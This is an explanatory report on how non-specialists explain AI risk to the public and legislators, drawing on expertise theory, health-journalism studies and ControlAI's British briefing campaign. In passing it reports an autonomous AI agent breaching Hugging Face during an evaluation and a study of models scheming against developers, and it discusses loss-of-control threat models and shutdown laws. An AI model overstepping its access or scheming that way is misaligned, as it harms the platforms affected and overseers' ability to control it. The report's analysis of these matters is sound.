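# Generalist communicators and the explanation of AI risk to the public and to policymakers

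## What a generalist communicator is and needs to know

Generalist communicators explain the risks of artificial intelligence to people outside the field. They have a working knowledge of the core facts, the main actors and the policy options, but do not follow the research itself. Video presenters, campaign staff, general reporters, parliamentary librarians and volunteers do this work. The risks they describe come mostly from frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These risks range from fraud and hacking to human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

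Many people in the audience now have AI laws to vote on. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Democrats won both chambers, but the form their AI legislation would take was still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The members who take their seats in January will choose between bills whose differences a newcomer can easily miss. Most members will probably hear about those differences from an aide, a campaigner or a journalist before they hear from a researcher.

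### Three kinds of communicator

Some researchers explain their own field to outsiders, which counts as expert-led translation when they write or control the explanation. Specialist translators, such as beat reporters and newsletter writers, do no research but read the papers and bills and talk every week to the people who write them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the weekly newsletter Transformer, compared three proposed American laws within days of the newest appearing and noted that none would override stronger state laws. A generalist typically learns this kind of detail from Hashim and colleagues, or from someone who has read them. The same person can be a specialist on Congress and a generalist on machine learning.

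The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew the distinction that best separates these people. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists, even if one cannot do the work. People who can do the work normally have both. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call those who have only interactional expertise "special interactional experts", such as social scientists and "high level journalists".

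The standard is high, as their main example shows. Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project, about whether unforeseen noise could spoil the new four-kilometre instruments. Barish's reply seemed decisive. He said a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a configuration the large instruments would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish granted that a new configuration could bring noise of its own, though he called it technical and not fundamental.

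When Collins annotated the transcript, he stopped just before his own question and invited readers to guess it. He wrote that readers who could not guess it had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear account of the physics had made them feel they understood. The warning applies to generalists both when they learn from clear accounts and when they produce them.

Collins needed nearly a decade of immersion before he could pass as a gravitational wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, and even then the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out stylistic giveaways. The skill did not entitle him to settle the physics, and he accepted that Barish remained responsible for making the judgement about noise. Collins and Evans also suspect that such fluency decays without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs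 testing.

The minimum they set is knowing which publications the specialists take seriously. They give the campaign against the MMR vaccine as a case where people lacked this knowledge. Parents and journalists had strong views and a large stake but could not tell a sound paper from a crank one. Most generalists on AI do not meet this minimum. A volunteer who has read a briefing pack and a dozen news stories cannot know which of two safety papers the field has quietly discarded.

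Such a volunteer's knowledge ranks lower on the scale that Collins and Evans set out in their book *Rethinking Expertise*. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book, puts "beer-mat" knowledge, enough for a pub quiz, at the bottom, followed by knowledge from serious journalism and popular books, then knowledge of the research papers. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the scheme, popular understanding is appropriate only to settled science. AI risk is far from settled, and this is the most serious theoretical reason to doubt generalists. It matters less when they explain matters of public record, such as who signed a statement or what a bill requires, because nobody needs years among researchers to get those right.

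Critics have objected to the category for opposite reasons. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins weakened the idea by putting activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level. Plaisance and Kennedy, whom Collins and Evans answer in the 2015 paper, wanted a looser category that would include anyone able to talk productively with specialists. A well-briefed campaigner might then qualify. The strict reading is more useful here because it comes with a test of whether the speaker can handle questions that the briefing did not cover.

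### The core facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers the facts that a generalist most needs, three of which are especially important.

- Developers train models and do not write their behaviour line by line. A model is a network whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, developers show it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training they refine it with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. They then add filters, tools and an interface to make a product. The inner workings remain poorly understood, so developers depend heavily on tests, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.
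- Misuse means that a person employs AI to do harm, for instance in a scam, a cyberattack or an attempt to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues keep this apart from malfunctions, where the system itself goes wrong, and from systemic effects such as job losses.
- Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to coincide: systems able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

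Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. An agent acting without permission is not enough to meet the definition of loss of control; people must also be unable to regain control, or able to do so only at extreme cost. A communicator who equates the breach with loss of control, or describes it as an ordinary software bug, will mislead people.

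### The key actors

The main American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry uses. The heads of all six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). China has its own developers, including DeepSeek. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and which can't be withdrawn afterwards.

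The companies that build AI models do much of the testing. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary. Government bodies also work on testing, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Private auditors have become involved more recently. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, which oversees the subject for the administration, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

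### The policy options

The proposals before American lawmakers in late 2026 form a rough scale, from telling the government about a model to not building it.

- Disclosure: developers explain how they assess risks and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers this ground.
- Audits: outsiders check the developer's account. The September accord provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research group, wants audits required of every frontier developer, AP reports.
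- Shutdown powers: the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or stop a system after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
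- Power to block a release: a regulator tests advanced models and may stop a dangerous one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that paired this power with a legal duty of care. The revised FRONTIER Act also contains it, as does the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- Licensing: a company may not release an advanced model until the government approves it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way.
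- A pause or a ban: developers stop for a time, or never build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Crowell & Moring list bans on superintelligence among the ideas with some bipartisan support, and one newly elected member, William Lawrence of Michigan, called for a pause.

A generalist communicator needs to know the details of bills and incidents, not just their names. For example, it is doubtful that the Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though it is easy to present the bill as the answer to the breach because Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test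 and involved an unreleased model.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Generalists seldom have the standing to assess extinction risk themselves, so they quote people who do. The credibility they gain this way is cited authority. Its most convenient source is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

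The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that staff verified each signature by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed. Lieu signed three years before his Kill Switch Act.

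Some of the press was suspicious. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An executive who calls his product potentially lethal also advertises its power. But this motive is more plausible for company heads than for the climate scientists and arms-control specialists who also signed the warning.

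A more common problem is that speakers overstate the sentence. The signatories endorsed a priority but gave no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about, so "experts agree that AI will probably kill us" is a misquotation. Bengio signed the statement and also chaired the 2026 report, which records that some experts find extinction plausible while others find it implausible because they think systems will never have the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch them first. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. A generalist can learn this much in an afternoon, and an audience that hears only about the signatures doesn't learn about the disagreement.

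### The deficit model and its main difficulty

The simplest argument for explaining AI risk is that people lack facts and someone should supply them. Scholars of science communication call this the deficit model. In this model, public indifference or distrust comes from a lack of knowledge, and the remedy is one-way communication from experts to everyone else.

The main objection is that people do not judge risks by facts alone. Trust, values, emotion and the views of those around them also affect their judgments, and new information often does not change their attitudes. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for groups that work on existential risk, uses the risk scholar Ortwin Renn's distinction between disputes about technical knowledge, trustworthiness and values. Whether a model could help a novice make a weapon is a technical question,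 and good information helps. Whether to rely on OpenAI to report its own incidents is a question of trustworthiness, which depends on its record. How much economic growth to give up for safety is a question of values. Renn recommends dialogue for disputes about trustworthiness and values, and mediation as well for those about values.

Facts are still useful. A legislator who cannot tell an audit from a licence lacks knowledge that a short explanation can supply. The objection applies more strongly to general alarm. The Center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Those people would have learned little from another warning, but might have learned a good deal from an account of the available laws.

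The same review calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal and recommends measurable ones, such as informing people so that they choose careers in reducing the risk. But counting career choices doesn't measure understanding, since someone can change careers or sign a petition because of an explanation they misunderstood.

### Three questions for every case

An explanation can be judged on its accuracy, its effect on the audience, and how long it stays true. The fair test of accuracy is what a careful person could have known on the day, including where experts disagreed, and later events do not count against it. Knowledge, changed opinions and political action are separate effects that need separate evidence, and a view count is not evidence of any of them. A claim's shelf life is the time from its publication until it becomes false or misleading, and it can be short even when the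 speaker made no mistake. For example, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new obligations of their own on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force, so a volunteer still using the summer's briefing notes would have described the bill wrongly from that day on.

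## General and specialist reporters compared in health news

Health journalism offers the closest thing to a direct test of generalists against specialists, because reviewers have scored many health stories against fixed criteria. *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?* (Wilson, Robertson and colleagues, 2010) compared scores across types of author for 1,337 stories that twelve Australian outlets published between February 2004 and March 2009. The scores came from Media Doctor Australia, a website that reviews news about new treatments, procedures and diagnostic tests.

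### The Media Doctor ratings

Two reviewers independently marked each story against ten criteria. The reviewers came from a pool of 15 volunteers that included clinicians, public health specialists, researchers and journalists. Six criteria cover what a patient would want to know about a treatment: how new it is, whether it is available, what the alternatives are, how large the benefits are, what harm it can do and what it costs. The other four are whether the story reports the evidence, avoids "disease mongering" (making a condition look more common or serious than it is), consults independent experts and does not rely heavily on a media release. A story's score is the percentage of applicable criteria that it satisfied.

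Wilson and colleagues then searched for each author's name on Google. They classed authors with no visible speciality as general journalists, and those identified as health, medical or science reporters as health journalists. They put health journalists with ten or more stories on the site in a separate group, called specialists.

| Author of the story | Stories | Average score | Difference from unsigned stories, adjusted for outlet |
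|---|---|---|---|
| No byline | 320 | 44.1 | – |
| General journalist | 193 | 44.8 | +0.1 |
| Overseas media | 39 | 50.6 | +1.2 |
| News agency | 415 | 54.9 | +7.5 |
| Health journalist | 142 | 56.2 | +8.1 |
| Specialist health journalist | 228 | 59.6 | +12.5 |

Specialists' raw average was almost 15 points higher than general journalists'. Some of that gap reflects where they worked, and after adjustment it was about 12 points, or roughly one more criterion satisfied out of ten. Wilson and colleagues did not test this gap directly, because they compared every group with unsigned stories. But general journalists' stories scored no better than unsigned ones, and the confidence intervals for the two groups are far apart (−3.9 to 4.1 for general journalists, 8.9 to 16.2 for specialists), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

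The specialists' advantage is moderate, and they still failed about four criteria in ten. The outlet made a bigger difference than the author. The best outlet, the broadsheet Sydney Morning Herald, averaged 58.8, and the worst, the television programme Today Tonight, averaged 32.7. The gap between them was 26 points, compared with 15 between the best and worst groups of authors. After adjustment, agency copy, which any editor can buy, scored almost as well as stories by ordinary health journalists. Associated Press stories scored about 15 points higher than those from Agence France-Presse, though the margin of error was wide.

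Specialist knowledge may not explain the whole 12 points. Only eight people wrote the 228 specialist stories, so the result may partly reflect how good those eight reporters were. Specialists also have more say over what they cover. *Media coverage of health issues and how to work more effectively*, a qualitative study from 2010, describes how specialist reporters picked their own stories, drew on expert contacts they had built up and argued with editors about what to run. One said that on some days all they did was keep three bad stories out of the paper. General reporters have less power to refuse weak stories, which will probably score badly whoever writes them.

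The criteria measure whether a story contains the information a patient needs. The ratings therefore bear on the accuracy of an explanation, but not on whether readers understood it.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

Reporters often start from a press release, and the release may already be wrong. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, gathered 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the peer-reviewed article behind it and with the resulting news stories, of which there were 668. They counted any claim stronger than the article's wording as exaggeration. For example, if an article reported that people who drank more wine were more likely to have a disease, a release stating that wine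 causes the disease was exaggerated.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from correlational evidence | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

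Sumner and colleagues cautioned that this pattern does not prove that releases cause exaggeration in the news, since reporters might have overstated the same research in the same way without reading the releases. But a third or more of the releases overstated the research before any journalist had written about it. Press officers usually draft releases with the scientists and do not issue them without the scientists' approval, so Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists. In this report's terms, a university press release is expert-led translation, and the scientists' control over these releases did not prevent the overstatements.

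The true rate could be higher, because some journal articles are already exaggerated. It could also be lower in some cases, since authors sometimes word an article too cautiously and a stronger statement in the release may be fair. Sumner and colleagues thought exaggerated articles were the more likely problem. They found little evidence that exaggeration wins coverage, which is the obvious motive for it. Exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to news on each measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

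Journalists add errors of their own, as the last column of the table shows, and also leave out caveats. Aike Vonk, a doctoral researcher, compared dozens of press releases about plastic in the ocean with more than a hundred news articles. In Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation*, she describes a release about a mealworm that could eat plastic. The Australian researchers had said that much more work was needed before it could help clean up the sea. The news articles left this out and gave the impression that the problem was solved.

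### Replications and a trial

The finding has held up well for causal claims but less well for advice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from leading journals, including the Lancet and Nature. The journal releases exaggerated advice in 23 per cent of cases and causal claims in 21 per cent, less often than the university releases. Still, four in five news stories overstated the causal claim when the release had done so, compared with about one in four when it had not.

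In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the same 20 universities as the original study, which several of them had worked on. The results for causal claims were almost identical. News stories exaggerated 82 per cent of the time when the release did and 16 per cent when it did not. The link also held for animal research but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suggest that this was due to a weakness in the measure. The coding rules would count it as exaggerated advice if a press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate to a story about its benefits.

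The share of releases that turned animal findings into human ones fell from 36 to 21 per cent between the two samples. Most of the universities had signed an agreement in the meantime to be open about animal research, and Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the fall. They also describe an independent Dutch study of 129 releases, which found the same strong link between releases and news. But exaggerated releases in that study were about one and a half times as likely to get coverage, so there may be an incentive to exaggerate in some places.

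In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with nine British press offices to test whether better press releases cause better news. Before each of 312 releases went out, they randomly assigned it to one of four groups. One group received suggestions to make the causal claims fit the evidence. Another received a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, a third received both, and a control group received a trivial change of wording. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

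The measured effect was small. Headlines fitted the evidence in 56 per cent of news stories when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, and in 52 per cent when they had not. For the main claims in the text, the difference was too small to be significant. Press offices turned down some suggestions, and many releases in the other groups were already careful, which diluted the result. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they actually contained, 60 per cent of headlines fitted the evidence after a careful release and 32 per cent after a careless one. That comparison was not randomised, so careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduced coverage.

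Press releases may also have changed since the first study. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported fewer causal overstatements in releases after 2014.

### How far the results apply to AI risk

A general reporter on a health story can ask how many patients were in the trial, what the comparison group received and how many people got better. A reporter covering AI risk has few equivalent questions to ask. Researchers can test whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but they can't run a trial to measure the risk of human extinction.

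Reviewers could still use some of the Media Doctor criteria to check whether an AI story reports the evidence, describes the alternatives, quotes an independent expert and goes beyond the company's announcement. A general reporter could meet all four with some effort. But "quantified the benefits" has no good counterpart for extinction risk, because any figure is a contested estimate, and reviewers would disagree about whether a story without one was incomplete or prudent.

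AI Snake Oil's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of* includes the nearest thing to rating criteria for AI news, a checklist that draws on more than 50 articles from major publications. The checklist is meant to help readers and journalists detect hype, so it is more useful for judging inflated claims about what AI can do than for judging stories that play down a danger.

The press-release studies are also hard to repeat for AI news. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration by comparing each release with the peer-reviewed article behind it. Much AI news starts with a company announcing its own product, often with no such article. The risk that reporters will repeat a distortion is probably greater there, since the company has a product to sell as well as a reputation to build. The researcher Felix Simon told Straight Arrow News, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s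 happening*, that journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value.

Research on AI news has mostly examined which sources reporters quote. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent dwelt mainly on its benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted no such person. As in the Australian ratings, the results varied considerably by outlet. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38 per cent in the New York Times still emphasised the costs, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

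These articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The study also measured tone, and an article with a favourable tone can still be accurate.

Later evidence on sourcing is mixed. In New York Times coverage from January to March 2024, 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found that scientists appeared almost as often as businesspeople in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. When they sorted the people quoted by expertise, using Collins and Evans's categories, those who knew how to build AI products outnumbered those who could explain and assess how the technology works, so readers got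 few independent evaluations.

None of this work classifies AI stories by who wrote them. A search for 2025 and 2026 studies comparing the accuracy or sourcing of AI news by type of reporter found none. The size of any specialist advantage in AI reporting is therefore unknown, and the 12-point specialist advantage in Australian health news is not an estimate of it.

Early coverage of COVID-19 may be a closer parallel to coverage of AI risk than ordinary health news is, because the science was unsettled and changed quickly. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian newsrooms, describes many non-specialists having to report on the pandemic and bringing habits from politics, business and sport. But specialist reporters also presented the uncertainty in political terms, partly because they thought poor official communication was making it worse.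 This evidence concerns framing and does not show who made more mistakes. It suggests that specialists and generalists may write more alike when there is no settled result to report.

Specialist reporters probably have the largest advantage over generalists in AI stories that depend on judging evidence, such as whether a safety test supports a company's conclusion, and a smaller advantage in those about matters of public record.

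Most audiences will not have a specialist reporter to turn to in any case. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. The essay is by a colleague of Hashim's at Tarbell, which supports AI journalism and has an interest in showing that the field is short of staff. Even if the true numbers are several times higher, general reporters will write much of what the public reads about AI risk.

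## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

Legislators are no more likely than newspaper readers to have a specialist they can ask. In December 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, began offering British parliamentarians private briefings on extinction risk. It started with no contacts in Parliament and has had about three people working on the British campaign. It also sponsors online videos and briefs legislators in the United States, Canada and Germany, but its results in Britain are the best documented.

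### From cold email to signature

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is García Martínez's detailed account of the briefings she gave between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 as a policy adviser at ControlAI. Just over a third of the parliamentarians she met were MPs and a similar share were peers. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone did not reply, she kept writing, because an overloaded office tends to answer whatever is at the top of the inbox. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

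Two advisers usually led each briefing, which took about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks. They had few people to ask, since an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

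The advisers explained how developers train AI (it is "grown, not built") and that people could lose control of it. They pointed out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe first, and asked why AI should be different. García Martínez also brought press cuttings and a ControlAI poll, run with YouGov, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She kept about four-fifths of the pitch fixed and experimented with the rest.

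The advisers then asked the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. They hoped signatories would also speak publicly and act in Parliament, for example by securing a debate or tabling an amendment.

It is hard to tell whether the advisers are generalists. García Martínez does not describe her training or earlier career, and someone in her job could follow the research closely. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, used to work at the AI company Conjecture. A generalist could give the pitch, since most of it is core facts, well-known names and a policy request.

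### Opening with the signatories

García Martínez writes that if she opened a briefing by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it. As a policy adviser, she says, she lacks "the authority or perceived credibility" to make that case convincingly alone. Instead, she began by quoting the Statement on AI Risk. She handed over the list of signatories, explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians noticed Bill Gates on the list. She then told them that the names had surprised her too and that she had asked herself what was worrying these people, and she used the rest of the briefing to answer that question.

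García Martínez cites authority with some care. She quotes the sentence accurately and does not present it as a prediction, and the listener can check the names. But her talking points include no expert who considers extinction implausible, although the International AI Safety Report, which she recommends as a source on loss of control, records in its 2026 edition that experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible.

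Some parliamentarians objected that technology executives exaggerate the power of AI to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some former employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is good evidence that they believe their own warnings, though they could still be wrong about the size of the risk.

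An adviser also needs to know the research behind the examples. García Martínez recommends a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and often mentions an article about it in The Times. The paper showed that models could scheme against their developers. A listener might reasonably ask whether the researchers had set the models up to do it. To a degree they had, since they instructed the models to pursue a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help. The result is therefore better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. An adviser who knew only the newspaper article might have a good script but lack the interactional expertise to explain this.

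### How many signed

By mid-May 2025, roughly two dozen lawmakers supported the campaign, one in three of those García Martínez had met. Andrea (2026) reported over 110 British supporters by January 2026 and a conversion rate of about one in two. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held over 160 meetings and the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster. The conversion rate was 48.5 per cent.

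The May 2026 figures appear in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, an allied group that some ControlAI staff founded. They relied partly on data from ControlAI, let it comment on their draft, and concluded that the organization deserved more funding. They disclose this conflict of interest.

The two rates differ partly because they count different things. García Martínez gives the share of all the lawmakers she met, while the later rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If a peer heard the pitch in May 2025 and signed in July, that signature would be missing from the first figure but could be in the second. Later advisers also had more practice and could show a longer list of colleagues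 who had signed. The rise from a third to a half is therefore weak evidence that the briefings themselves became more persuasive.

Some people signed without a meeting, so it would be misleading to divide the 125 signatories by the 160 meetings and report a rate of 78 per cent. If each meeting had been with one new politician, a 48.5 per cent rate would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come by some other route. This estimate is rough, since 160 is a minimum and some meetings may have included several politicians, but a good part of the total may not be evidence of a briefing's effect.

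lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The comparison is less flattering if it covers only MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 of them in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months. The Pledge did have a wealthy chairman and a cause that was already popular.

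### Two debates and an amendment

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first, on 8 January, by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. Lord Hunt secured the second, on 29 January, to discuss an international moratorium. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee thanked ControlAI for its support during that debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government rejected a moratorium, and a minister argued that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

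Peers cited authorities much as García Martínez had. In his question, Lord Fairfax quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that might escape human control. According to Parallel Parliament, a speaker on 29 January quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then a sentence from the government's AI Security Institute about a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Another peer had quoted the same sentence three days earlier, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. Both may have taken it from a campaign briefing, though the Institute's report was recent and they could have found it themselves.

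Observers disagreed about how much the peers knew. *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, compared the Lords to Caligula declaring war on the sea god Neptune. The blogger lovkush, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, thought the peers had done their background reading. The two writers also differ on whether the risk deserves attention, so neither is a neutral judge.

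The campaign came closest to changing the law with amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it. The amendment would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, if an AI system had compromised important networks and created a catastrophic risk. It would have required data centre operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and the government to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI". The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

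NC12 was among the amendments up for debate in the Commons on 16 June, but MPs never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP lists three votes that day, all on other amendments. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

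NC12 also left a gap by covering only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Like the American Kill Switch Act, it would probably have missed the breach of Hugging Face in July, which involved an unreleased model.

The government then tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, considered it too weak, because it lets the government gather information only after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

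ControlAI had spent nearly two years warning legislators about "loss of control", and the phrase is now close to entering British law. But Miller writes that the Hugging Face breach is widely seen as the reason for the new clause. The briefings may have made Parliament more ready to respond, but there is no way to tell how much they contributed.

### What a signature shows

A signature is good evidence of support, provided that one looks at what the parliamentarian signed. The text has three parts:

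- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI is good for growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

The first part accurately reports what other people said. The second is bolder than the 2023 statement because it presents a disputed forecast as fact. The third asks the government to keep a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto. lgonza rates the whole as a "high" commitment, but the policy request was fairly safe for a Labour MP.

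The text does not mention a ban on superintelligence, so the signatures of 125 British parliamentarians do not imply support for one. ControlAI itself wants a worldwide ban and briefs members of the US Congress on the need for it, according to its page on its American work. It counts over 100 briefings of members and staff.

Even leading supporters have mixed reasons. Baroness Berger, the campaign's most prominent voice in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development. For her, success would mean both serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. These aims are compatible, and the campaign statement also praises specialised AI. But the total number of supporters doesn't show whether a colleague signed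 mainly because of Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models or because they feared extinction.

The campaign has clearly won attention. lgonza credits ControlAI with spearheading both Lords debates, and Foster's thanks support part of that claim. Questions continued afterwards, and on 3 February Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence to arrive. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister answered that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. ControlAI is not solely responsible for this attention, because MI5's public warning in October 2025 had given peers another reason to raise the subject.

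There is much less evidence of understanding. García Martínez says that parliamentarians often told her they had learned a great deal, but she warns that they are polite and rarely admit that a meeting was a waste of time. She prefers tangible signals, such as signatures and introductions, which are better evidence of enthusiasm than compliments but do not measure understanding either.

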